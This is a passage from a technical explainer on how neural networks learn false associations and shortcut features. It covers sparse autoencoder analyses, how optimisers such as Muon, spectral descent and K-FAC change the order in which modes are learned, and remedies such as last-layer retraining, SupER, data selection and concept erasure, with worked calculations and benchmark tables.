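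When Stecher and colleagues removed all 51 long-lasting features from the smaller model at once, its prediction loss rose by 0.90. Removing a similar number of shorter-lived broad features raised it by 0.57, and removing narrow ones made almost no difference. The uncertainty ranges of the first two results overlap, but the gap was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. Removing features one at a time did not reveal these differences. Nearly all the effect in the smaller model came from 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to broken characters and text boundaries. The other 32 features had clearer meanings, and removing them together had no measurable effect.

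In the last layer examined in the smaller model, the number of active autoencoder features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss continued to fall. The layer's activations had become concentrated in fewer dimensions, and the autoencoder could no longer represent them well. By the end of training, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. Someone who only counted features might have concluded that the network could no longer make most of the distinctions it had learned.

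### Separating the tool's error from the network's

A simple test for hedging is to train autoencoders of several widths on the same activations. If two features share a latent in a narrow autoencoder but have separate latents in a wider one, the narrow autoencoder merged features that are distinct in the activations. If they still share a latent in the wider one, the network itself may have merged them, or the wider autoencoder may be too narrow. Absorption becomes more common as width increases, so researchers should also check whether a general latent fails to activate for specific members of its category.

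Testing a probe within one category can reveal whether it relies on the category, much as within-category covariance can for predictions. In the example with two categories, the probe that detects only the category gives the same answer for every item within a category. Within each category, the average of its accuracy on items with the feature and its accuracy on items without it is therefore 50 percent.

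Researchers can test whether the network uses a distinction by removing the corresponding direction from its activations and checking whether its predictions change. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes this approach in earlier work on language models. When the false prediction peaks, the four-item network predicts flying at 0.51 for the canary and 0.43 for the salmon. Removing the direction that separates the two changes both predictions to 0.47. After training, the same removal changes the predictions from 1 and 0 to 0.5 for both. A probe could detect flying perfectly at either time, but only the trained network relies heavily on that direction for its predictions.

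However, removing a direction that mixes two features can create a false link between them. Suppose an activation contains only the parent feature from the hedging example. Subtracting the latent's contribution also subtracts 0.22 of the child, which was not present. A later unit that responds only to the child would receive −0.22 instead of 0 and appear to depend on the parent. If the effect disappears when researchers repeat the removal with a separate parent latent from a wider autoencoder, it came from the tool, not the network.

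## Changing the optimiser

A deep linear network predicts that salmon can fly because gradient descent learns strong modes before weak ones. Other optimisers, or rules for turning gradients into weight changes, treat the modes differently. Muon, introduced in 2024, updates all modes equally. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, note that it trains networks faster than the usual optimisers and that DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. They ask what a network might lose in exchange for the speed.

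### One step of Muon

Muon treats each table of weights as a matrix, not as a list of separate numbers. At each step it adds the current gradient to a fading sum of earlier gradients, known as momentum. It then splits the result into modes with a singular value decomposition, G = USVᵀ, sets every nonzero singular value in S to 1, and changes the weights by

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

where η is the learning rate. A full decomposition at every step would take too long in a large network, so Muon uses an iterative approximation called Newton–Schulz. Spectral gradient descent is a simplified version for theoretical work, with an exact decomposition and no momentum.

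In a two-layer linear network trained by gradient descent, a mode grows faster the stronger it is in the data and the larger it has already become. Setting the singular values of each weight update to 1 removes both effects.

Dragutinović and colleagues give a theorem for this case, which they credit to Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. If the weights start close to zero and line up with the modes of the data, a mode's strength in each layer grows in direct proportion to time. The strength of the mode in the whole network is the product of the two:

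a(t) = min(t², s)

All modes grow at the same absolute speed until each reaches its singular value s. The time a mode needs is proportional to √s, so the weakest mode finishes first, unlike under gradient descent.

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) independently derive the same order in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. They also construct a learning-rate schedule that aligns the weights with the data almost perfectly in two steps, so the assumption about the starting weights is less restrictive than it looks.

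### "Salmon can fly" falls below zero

None of these papers applies the theorem to the salmon, but the calculation is short. The network's prediction for whether the salmon can fly is still a weighted sum of the three learned fractions, with weights ¼, ¼ and −½ in the order of the table's columns. Each fraction is now min(t², s)/s, where the singular value s is √7, √3 and 1 respectively.

| Time | All items | Animals–plants | Canary–salmon | "Salmon can fly" | "Canary can fly" | Total squared error |
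|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 9.06 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1.00 | −0.26 | 0.74 | 3.24 |
| 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The prediction now falls instead of rising. It reaches −0.26 at time 1, when the canary–salmon mode is complete, and returns to 0 as the two stronger modes approach completion. (These times are not comparable with those for gradient descent, because the step sizes differ.) Growing all modes at the same absolute speed therefore reverses the error instead of removing it. In the same time, a weak mode completes a larger fraction of its growth than a strong one, so the negative contribution is now closer to its final value than the positive ones are.

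The negative value also follows from all four modes having equal strength until time 1. This makes the predicted feature lists of any two items orthogonal, meaning that their feature-by-feature products sum to zero. The canary and the salmon both grow and move, and these shared features contribute positive products. Only negative predictions for things that one animal does and the other doesn't can cancel them, so the network predicts −0.26 for the salmon flying and −0.26 for the canary swimming.

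The network also exaggerates how far flying and swimming exclude each other. Its predictions for the two features have a correlation of −0.71 from the start until time 1, compared with −1/3 in the data.

The reversed error is probably the less harmful of the two. It is smaller, and nobody who needs only a yes or no would read −0.26 as a yes. By time 1 the network also separates the two animals clearly, whereas a network trained by gradient descent hardly distinguishes them when its error is greatest. The drawback is that the network has learned general features less well than specific ones at time 1, giving the canary 0.74 for flying but only 0.48 for moving and 0.38 for growing.

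This does not depend on depth. Vasudeva and colleagues show that spectral descent also gives the modes of a shallow linear network equal absolute speed, with strength growing in proportion to t instead of t². The prediction for the salmon then passes through the same values, including −0.26.

Actual training would also be noisier than the table shows. Once the network has learned a mode, only noise remains in that mode's direction, and setting singular values to 1 turns even slight noise into a full-sized step. Dragutinović and colleagues saw the learned strengths oscillate around their targets for this reason, and adding momentum did not stop the oscillation.

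### Equal fractions instead of equal speeds

Equal fractional progress removes the error, and this condition also keeps a shallow network free of it under gradient descent. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, describe an optimiser that meets the condition in deep networks too, although they do not discuss false associations. They derive growth equations for six optimisers in deep linear networks, assuming that the layers are balanced and aligned with the data.

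The optimiser is K-FAC, which divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature of the error. For a mode in a network of L layers, this cancels the factor that depth adds and leaves

da/dt = L(s − a)

When K-FAC runs without damping and every mode starts at zero, all modes have completed the same fraction, 1 − exp(−Lt), at any time t, and the prediction for "salmon can fly" stays at 0. In practice, K-FAC needs a damping constant, which is added to the curvature to keep the division stable. Modes that are weak compared with this constant start slowly, as they do under gradient descent. With a damping of 0.1 and starting strengths of 0.0001, the calculated prediction for "salmon can fly" rises to 0.11.

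Adam, long the default optimiser for deep networks, has a similar constant. In a simplified version that omits Adam's memory of past gradients, Sabanayagam and Lucey find that modes with large gradients grow as they do under Muon, and modes with small gradients grow as they do under gradient descent. This holds only if each mode has its own weights. Adam rescales weights one by one, but every mode in the four-item table is spread over several items, so the result gives little evidence about the salmon. Shampoo, an older optimiser related to Muon, starts like gradient descent, and weak modes catch up once it has accumulated a history of gradients.

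Sabanayagam and Lucey also look at modes that the network carries but the data do not support. Muon brings such a mode to exactly zero in finite time, while gradient descent only approaches zero, and more slowly in deeper networks. This could matter for false associations left over from earlier training, which deep linear networks are slow to unlearn. The same optimiser can therefore learn weak modes quickly and remove unsupported ones quickly.

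### Small batches bring the old order back

The theorem for spectral descent assumes that every step uses all the training data. Real training uses small random batches, and Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this changes the outcome. In the theorem, a mode's update depends only on the sign of s − a, so it is the same size however small the gap is. Noise from small batches sometimes flips that sign. When s − a is small compared with the noise, the update increases a only slightly more often than it decreases it, and the average update is proportional to s − a. Strong modes therefore get larger updates again, on average.

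For strong noise and after a change of time scale, the equation for a mode in a two-layer network becomes

da/dt = √a·(s − a)

which from tiny weights gives a = s·tanh²(√s·t/2). Put into the four-item table, this makes the prediction for "salmon can fly" positive again, with a peak of 0.12. In deeper networks the equation approaches the one for a two-layer network under gradient descent. Since training without noise pushes the prediction below zero and strong noise pushes it above, some intermediate batch size might leave very little error in either direction.

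| Optimiser, two layers | Growth of a mode | "Salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2a(s − a) | Rises to 0.43 |
| Spectral descent, all data in each step | 2√a until a = s | Falls to −0.26 |
| Spectral descent, strong batch noise | √a·(s − a) | Rises to 0.12 |
| K-FAC, damping 0.1 | 2a(s − a)/(a + 0.1) | Rises to 0.11 |
| K-FAC, no damping | 2(s − a) | Stays at 0 |

Every entry in the last column is calculated. Nobody appears to have measured an illusory correlation under Muon, spectral descent or K-FAC. The papers report singular values, accuracy and the rank of weight matrices, but not predictions about single items that contradict the training data. One could test this with little compute by training the small networks of Saxe and colleagues with Muon at several batch sizes and recording the networks' predictions for the salmon at every step.

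Jacobs and Burkholz confirm the change of order in simulations of matrix factorisation, where small batches made the modes appear one after another. The delays between modes were longer than their equation predicts. They suggest this is because they modelled the noise as equal in all directions, whereas real batch noise varies with direction. The figure of 0.12 may therefore be too low.

Their evidence from larger networks is indirect. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions a matrix uses substantially, at the end of training. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave lower ranks, and in one part of the attention layers the rank rose by about 42 percent from the smallest batches to the largest. The effect was tiny in a language model with 162 million parameters. Making the batches four times as large raised the total rank by 0.6 percent,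 from about 42,930 to 43,180, and by half as much when the learning rate rose with the batch size. A lower final rank fits the idea that networks learn strong modes first, but it does not show the order in which they learned them.

### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences of equal speed using a spurious feature in the input. They added one pixel to each training image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in a position that depended on the digit. A small convolutional network could then identify a 3 by its shape or by the position of its pixel. Like the water behind the waterbirds, the pixel predicts the label in training.

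They evaluated the network on four sets:

| Evaluation set | Image | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Digit with its own pixel | Both agree |
| Digit only | Digit without a pixel | The digit |
| Misaligned, digit | Digit with another digit's pixel | The digit |
| Misaligned, pixel | The same images | The pixel's digit |

With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy on the test set and on the digit-only set rose together for a long time, and the two curves separated only when digit-only accuracy peaked. With Muon they separated earlier, which means the network was already using the pixel. On the misaligned images, the network trained by gradient descent ended up following the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Training for ten times as many epochs did not reverse the result for gradient descent. A linear probe could read both features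 from the last hidden layer of either network throughout training, so the Muon network still represented the digit, but the pixel gained more influence over its answer.

The result depends on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, and gradient descent learns it first and relies on it. When the pixel is bright, it becomes the stronger feature, and gradient descent relies on it instead. Muon learns both features at the same time in either case. Dragutinović and colleagues found the same crossover when only 95 or 90 percent of the training images had the pixel. Their account of strong and weak features is an analogy with singular values, since they inferred each feature's strength from the network's answers and did not measure it separately. But the account predicts the crossover, unlike a general claim that one optimiser is better with spurious features.

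### Rare classes

Much of the evidence for Muon comes from data in which the useful feature is the weak one. Vasudeva and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that colour and digit matched in 99 percent of training images. All the optimisers they compared did almost perfectly on images with the usual colours, but Muon did better than the others on images with the opposite colours, especially early in training. The strongest modes of these images encode colour and weaker ones encode the digit's shape, so this experiment corresponds to the bright pixel. Muon also did better on the rare classes in a set of CIFAR photographs where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones.

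For a linear model of classes with unequal frequencies, spectral descent provably reaches a lower error on the rarest class than gradient descent if training stops early, though both methods eventually arrive at the same solution. The formulas in the proof also explain why learning every mode at the same absolute speed works so well here. With class frequencies of 50, 30 and 20 percent, as in the proof's accompanying illustration, the three modes have to reach strengths of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62. Rare classes contribute less to the gradient, but the associations that the network must learn for them are nearly as strong as the others. Modes learned at equal speed have therefore completed close to equal fractions of their final strength at any point in training. In the four-item table, every item is equally common but the modes differ in strength by a factor of 2.6, so at equal speeds the weaker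 modes finish first, which produces the reversed error.

Spectral descent should also help with exceptions. In the eight-leaf tree, gradient descent corrects the sign of its prediction for a single exceptional leaf only late in training. Spectral descent gets the sign right from the first step, although its prediction overshoots to a calculated −1.33 before settling at −1.

### Shared structure

In the four-item table, this separation temporarily removes shared structure from the hidden layer. Until time 1, while all modes have the same strength, the hidden activities of the canary and the salmon are at right angles. A network taught a new fact about the canary through its output weights during this period would not extend it to the salmon at all. By the end of training, the overlap is the same as under gradient descent, because both methods reach the same balanced solution.

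It can become permanent when the training data don't fully determine what the network should learn. Dragutinović and colleagues showed this with a routing task, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Their linear network has seven input sources and seven outputs, each with its own weights, and one shared hidden layer. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed vector that is the same for every output. Training covers only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs.

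Gradient descent and spectral descent both brought the training error to zero, but only the network trained by gradient descent also gave the right answers for the 35 combinations left out of training. It could do this because it had learned one common code for the four numbers. The hidden layer of the network trained by spectral descent used many more directions than the four that the task requires, which suggests that the network had stored the training combinations separately.

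The size of the gradient again explains this. A hidden pathway that serves many combinations receives a gradient from each of them, so under gradient descent it grows much faster than a pathway that serves only one, and it solves the task before the separate pathways have grown much. Under spectral descent, all the pathways grow at the same speed. The same accumulation of gradients makes a network wrongly predict that the salmon can fly, but here it leads to correct answers.

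This experiment also suggests that small batches may not always fix the problem. Each step used one random example from each of the 14 combinations, so the gradients were noisy, yet spectral descent still missed the common code. The digit experiment also used small batches, of only 64 images. Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise can restore the order of learning, but they do not show that ordinary amounts of noise always do so.

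The evidence from transformers is weaker. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and then tested it on steps of −2. With gradient descent it handled these almost as well as steps of 2, but with Muon it did badly. Adam failed too, so the failure is not specific to Muon. However, gradient descent lost its advantage when they changed the loss to cross-entropy, normalised the layers, added the usual feed-forward layers or made the attention heads smaller. Language models normally have the first three.

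Results from larger networks suggest the opposite. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) finds that, in language models and image classifiers, features learned with Muon are more robust to corrupted inputs and more useful for new tasks than those learned with Adam or gradient descent. It treats a high effective rank as a sign of diverse features, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues treat it as a sign of memorisation in the routing task. Both interpretations may be right for their own data, since extra directions help when a new task needs them but do harm when a few common ones would have been enough.

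A proof for a simple model and experiments on several image collections support the benefit for rare classes. The evidence for the loss of shared structure is narrower. This loss is well demonstrated only in the routing task, where the mechanism is clear but the network is linear and very small.

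## Changing the data, the loss or the trained network

Researchers who keep ordinary gradient descent can still change the training data, the loss or the trained network. The right change depends on the cause of the error. If the network predicts that salmon can fly only because it has not yet learned to separate the salmon from the canary, longer training is enough. If the hidden layer is too narrow, longer training does not help and the layer needs more units. If weight decay suppresses the canary–salmon mode, a weaker penalty helps. Lowering the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the final value of "salmon can fly" from 0.13 to 0.03.

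None of these changes requires labels. However, longer training can make a model perform worse outside its training data. For example, Zucchet and colleagues' models began to give confident false answers about people who were not in that data.

### More weight on the features that separate siblings

A weak distinction takes a long time to learn, but rescaling the data can strengthen it. In the four-item table, flying, swimming, bark and petals are the features that separate siblings. Suppose we multiply their targets by a factor c before training and divide the network's predictions for them by c afterwards. Mistakes on these features then count c² times as much during training. The squared singular values become c² + 6 for the all-items mode, c² + 2 for animals against plants and c² for canary against salmon.

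| Factor c | All items | Animals–plants | Canary–salmon | Canary–salmon half learned | Peak of "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1 | Time 4.6 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 2.45 | 2 | Time 2.5 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3.87 | 3.32 | 3 | Time 1.7 | 0.19 |

The false prediction shrinks because the modes become closer in strength and so grow at more similar rates. Extra weight also counteracts weight decay. With c = 2 and a penalty of 0.5, the final prediction is 0.03 instead of 0.13. But the canary–salmon mode remains weaker than the other two no matter how large c is, so a network with only two hidden units still predicts 0.5.

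Giving more weight to a whole item is less useful. If the salmon counts three times as much as the canary, a network that cannot tell them apart predicts 1/4 instead of 1/2 for flying for both. But it also predicts 3/4 for swimming for both, so the false value for "canary can swim" rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The two false values always add up to 1. Giving more weight to examples with a high loss, as many methods do, would change nothing here, because all four items have the same loss throughout training.

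### Subtracting averages from the targets

Another approach is to subtract what the items have in common, so that the network has to learn only the differences. Subtracting the overall mean for flying, 1/4, changes the salmon's target from 0 to −1/4 and removes the all-items mode from the table. At prediction time, one adds 1/4 back, which gives

¼ + ¼ g(animals–plants) − ½ g(canary–salmon)

where g is again the fraction of a mode learned so far. This starts at 1/4 and still rises to 0.43, because the animal–plant mode remains.

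Subtracting the category means removes that mode too. The salmon's target becomes −1/2 and the canary's +1/2. One now has to add back 1/2 for an animal and 0 for a plant, and the salmon's prediction becomes

½ − ½ g(canary–salmon)

Subtracting the mean removes the rise, so the prediction starts at 1/2 and only falls. The false value is still there from the beginning, because adding the mean back produces it. It does not disappear any sooner at the same learning rate. At time 4 the prediction is 0.39, compared with 0.38 without the subtraction.

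The change instead helps by lowering the largest singular value from √7 to 1. Training then stays stable with a learning rate about 2.6 times as high, so the network can learn the canary–salmon mode in proportionally fewer epochs. The remaining table also has only two modes, so a network with two hidden units can learn it completely and bring its prediction for the salmon to 0.

Weight decay, however, becomes more harmful. With a penalty of 0.5, the final prediction is 0.25 instead of 0.13, because the penalty no longer shrinks the category mean but still halves the correction to that mean.

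The subtraction also removes the categories from the hidden layer. The canary and the salmon now differ in sign along their only mode, so their hidden activities point in opposite directions. If the network then learned a new property for the canary through its output weights, it would predict −1 for the salmon, compared with 0.37 without the subtraction.

Like Felsenstein's contrasts between species, this method requires the tree in advance. It also requires the category of every item at prediction time. If someone mistook the salmon for a plant, they would add the wrong means, and the fully trained network would give the salmon −1/2 for flying and 0 for moving.

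### Shortcuts that remain after training

In classifiers, the error usually comes from a spurious feature of the input, such as the water behind a waterbird. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how networks learn such features. They used artificial data in which they could control the difficulty of each feature.

Each input was a list of values, all +1 or −1. The core feature was a function of some of these values and always gave the correct label. The spurious feature was a simpler function of other values and agreed with the label with probability λ. In one task, both features were parities (products of several values), with four values in the spurious feature and ten in the core feature. In another, they were staircase functions, which a network can learn one term at a time. The main experiments used a network with 100 hidden units and a constant supply of new examples.

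The spurious feature slowed learning of the core feature, especially when λ was above about 0.8. Once a network relies on the spurious feature, it gets most examples right, and these contribute little to the gradient. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the gradient for the core feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its usual size, which is 36 percent for λ = 0.9 and 4 percent for λ = 0.99. Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

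It did so with different hidden units. Some had large weights on the spurious values and others on the core values, and the first group generally continued to represent the spurious feature after the second had learned the core feature. The spurious feature faded only when the correlation was weak, with λ around 0.6.

The loss function helps explain why. Suppose the network's output is γ_c times the core feature plus γ_s times the spurious feature. Before the network has learned the core feature, the best γ_s under cross-entropy loss is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.2 for λ = 0.9. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls, but calculation gives a limit of 1.1, half the initial value. (Qiu and colleagues give a limit of zero, which does not follow from their formula.) A spurious feature that usually agrees with the label still adds a little confidence on most examples, so minimizing the loss never reduces its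 weight to zero.

The evidence for separate units is weaker in image classifiers. For the waterbird photographs, 135 units mattered for recognising the bird, 72 for the background and only 6 for both. But two random selections of these sizes from the 1,622 units active before retraining would also share about 6. In a set of celebrity portraits, the overlap was 12 units, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The two features therefore share no more units than unrelated features would, but their units are not strictly separate.

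### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining may be enough if the hidden layers already represent the core feature. It freezes the rest of the network and fits new output weights to data in which all groups are equally common. A group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. In balanced data λ is 0.5, so the best γ_s is 0.

The weights that Qiu and colleagues measured fit this explanation. In the parity task, the average output weight of the core units was 1.6 times that of the spurious units before retraining and 57 times afterwards. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data raised the ratio only to 3.6.

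Retraining cannot make up for a core feature that the network has learned badly. In a harder staircase task with limited data, the retrained network's answers had a correlation of 0.62 with the core feature, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on balanced data from the start.

The method should also work on the salmon, although the experiments did not include errors of that kind. When the false prediction peaks, the hidden layer already separates the two animals slightly. By calculation, refitting the second weight table at that point would lower the prediction from 0.43 to 0.05 with a penalty of 0.01, but only to 0.25 with a penalty of 0.1. The improvement comes from fitting the output weights completely while the hidden layer stays fixed, not from balancing the data, since the four items are already equally common.

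Several other methods avoid group labels by relying on what a network learns early. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first network briefly and assumes that the shortcut fails on the examples this network gets wrong. It then gives those examples more weight in a second training run. This works in the parity task, where the network learns the spurious feature well before the core feature.

This approach fails when the network learns the shortcut and the intended feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues showed this with the harder staircase task and with composite images, in which one half showed a cat or a dog, which determined the label, and the other half showed a truck or a car, which served as the shortcut. At every stopping point, the overlap between the examples these methods picked out and the true minority was less than half of the two sets combined. Even with the best selection,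 accuracy on the worst group after the second run was 42 percent in the staircase task and 53 percent for the images, where guessing would give 50.

### Naming the broader category

If every waterbird in the training set appears against water and every landbird against land, the labels alone don't determine whether a classifier should learn to recognize the birds or the backgrounds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, resolve this ambiguity by giving the network the name of the superclass, here "bird".

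SupER compresses each photograph into a list of numbers and encourages these numbers to vary independently. It divides the list into two parts and trains a classifier on each. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, provides a map of the regions it associates with the word "bird". The training loss pushes the first classifier to rely on those regions and the second to rely on the rest of the photograph. At test time, SupER uses only the first classifier.

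A theorem about a linear model supports this choice. In the model, two features have a strong correlation ρ in training and none in testing, and only one of them generates the label. If we know which one it is, it is best to use it alone. If we do not know, and the signal is strong enough for the size of the training set, using both gives the best worst-case guarantee. Liu and colleagues therefore drop every feature unrelated to the superclass and keep as many related ones as possible.

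Keeping both features increases the excess error. If the features have equal variance, and that variance is the same in training and testing, the excess error is 2/(1 − ρ²) times as large as with the correct feature alone, or about 10.5 times for ρ = 0.9. This error shrinks as the training set grows, whereas the error from mistakenly dropping the correct feature does not.

The theorem also suggests that SupER would not help with the salmon. Moving, flying and swimming are all features of animals, so the word "animal" gives no reason to drop any of them.

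On photographs, SupER is most useful when the training set lacks some groups entirely. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group. Spawrious contains dog pictures in which breed and background are linked. Its figures are averages over six versions.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | SupER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% on the usual background | 64.9 | 89.7 | 84.4 |
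| Waterbirds, 100% on the usual background | 46.4 | 48.2 | 79.7 |
| Spawrious | 64.9 | 67.1 | 82.9 |

Retraining hardly helps in the second row because the training set contains no mismatched photographs to balance the groups. The 89.7 in the first row may be inflated. A network trained and tested on the same birds with the backgrounds removed reached only 85.6, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some methods have overfitted to this benchmark.

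Accuracy also depends on how broad the superclass is. When the researchers replaced "dog" with "animal" as the superclass for Spawrious, accuracy on the worst group fell by 4.8 points on average. They attribute the drop to "animal" matching the content of the pictures less closely.

### Choosing which examples to keep

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) discard most of the training data and train an ordinary classifier on the rest. They use two networks to help choose which examples to keep. The first trains for a tenth of the usual time, with more weight on examples it already fits well, so it should learn mainly the shortcut. The second trains with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its own output, so learning the shortcut again would do little to reduce its loss.

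The algorithm uses an example's average loss over training to measure how much a network has to memorise it. A high average loss in the first network suggests that the shortcut fails for that example, while one in the second suggests that the core feature is difficult. The algorithm keeps examples for which the shortcut seems to fail, up to the chosen limit. It fills the remaining places with examples that fit the shortcut, usually drawn from the full range of difficulty when the limit is low.

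With 10 percent of the data, accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

| Data set | Worst group, all data | Worst group, selected data | Average, all data | Average, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| Coloured MNIST digits | 56.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 91.8 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 79.4 | 87.3 | 85.0 |
| UrbanCars | 66.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.9 |

A smaller data set does not have this effect by itself. With a random 10 percent of the examples, accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.2 percent for Waterbirds and 1.8 percent for the coloured digits. The smaller set saves computing time only if others reuse the selected examples, because scoring the examples takes about 1.1 times as much computing time as an ordinary training run, and the final classifier trains for as many steps as it would on all the data.

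The Waterbirds results cannot be compared directly with those for SupER, because ordinary training reached 81.2 percent here and only 64.9 percent there.

The selection depends on the first network learning the shortcut early, an assumption that failed in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Fazla and Hashemi show that the network learns the shortcut first when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples that fit the shortcut. Their tests mostly use simple shortcuts such as backgrounds and colours, for which the condition probably holds.

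In hierarchical data, the examples on which the first network has a high loss would include true exceptions, such as a pine without leaves. Keeping them could help the network learn the exceptions sooner. But discarding most ordinary members of a category could weaken the general rule, as happened when Mun and colleagues trained a language model only on exceptions.

### Erasing the category

Concept erasure removes a concept from a trained network's activations. It uses a direction w that predicts the concept, such as the weights of a linear probe, scaled to length 1. It replaces each activation vector z with z − (w·z)w, which no longer varies along w. If another direction still predicts the concept, the method repeats the step with that direction.

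Erasing a bird classifier's representation of the background may do little harm if the network represents the bird along other directions. Erasing a category can do more harm, because many correct predictions depend on it. In the four-item network, the direction that separates animals from plants belongs to the animal–plant mode, so erasing it removes that mode's contribution from every prediction.

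| Prediction | When the false prediction peaks | After erasure | Fully trained | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Salmon can fly" | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| "Canary can fly" | 0.51 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "Salmon can move" | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Oak can move" | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| "Oak can fly" | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Total squared error | 1.73 | 4.68 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

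Erasure halves the false prediction about the salmon, but the network no longer predicts that animals move and trees do not. Erasure also creates a new false association between the oak and flying. In a fully trained network, where the prediction about the salmon is already correct, erasure only makes the predictions worse.

Likewise, in the earlier example with two categories of 50 items, erasing the category removes the false link between two features within a category if that link came from the category direction. But when the network is given only a new item's category, its accuracy on each feature falls from 80 percent to chance.

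It makes more sense to strengthen the network's weak distinction between the canary and the salmon. When the false prediction peaks, multiplying the slight difference between them in the hidden layer by 12 would change "salmon can fly" from 0.43 to −0.02 and leave "salmon can move" at 0.94. In a real network, such a large factor would also amplify any noise along that direction.

### Labels, tests and costs

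The classifier experiments all used shortcuts in the input, and none measured the false associations that a network forms because two items share a category. The evidence for those associations comes from the earlier simulations of small networks and the calculations above.

| Remedy | Evidence | Labels or knowledge required | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Simulations of shared-category errors | None | None on the training items |
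| More units or less weight decay | Calculation for the four-item table | None | None in the table |
| More weight on separating features | Calculation for the four-item table | Which features separate siblings | None after full training |
| Subtracting category means | Calculation for the four-item table | Every item's category, also at prediction time | New facts no longer extend to siblings |
| Last-layer retraining | Input shortcuts only | Group labels for a balanced set | None on Waterbirds at 95%, where the average rose from 90.7 to 93.6 |
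| SupER | Input shortcuts only, mainly backgrounds | Class labels, a superclass name and CLIP | 3.4 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds at 95% |
| Selecting 10% of the data | Input shortcuts only, mainly backgrounds and colours | Class labels | 5.1 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds, 2.3 on MetaShift |
| Erasing the category direction | Calculation for the four-item table | Category labels to find the direction | Loss of correct category knowledge |
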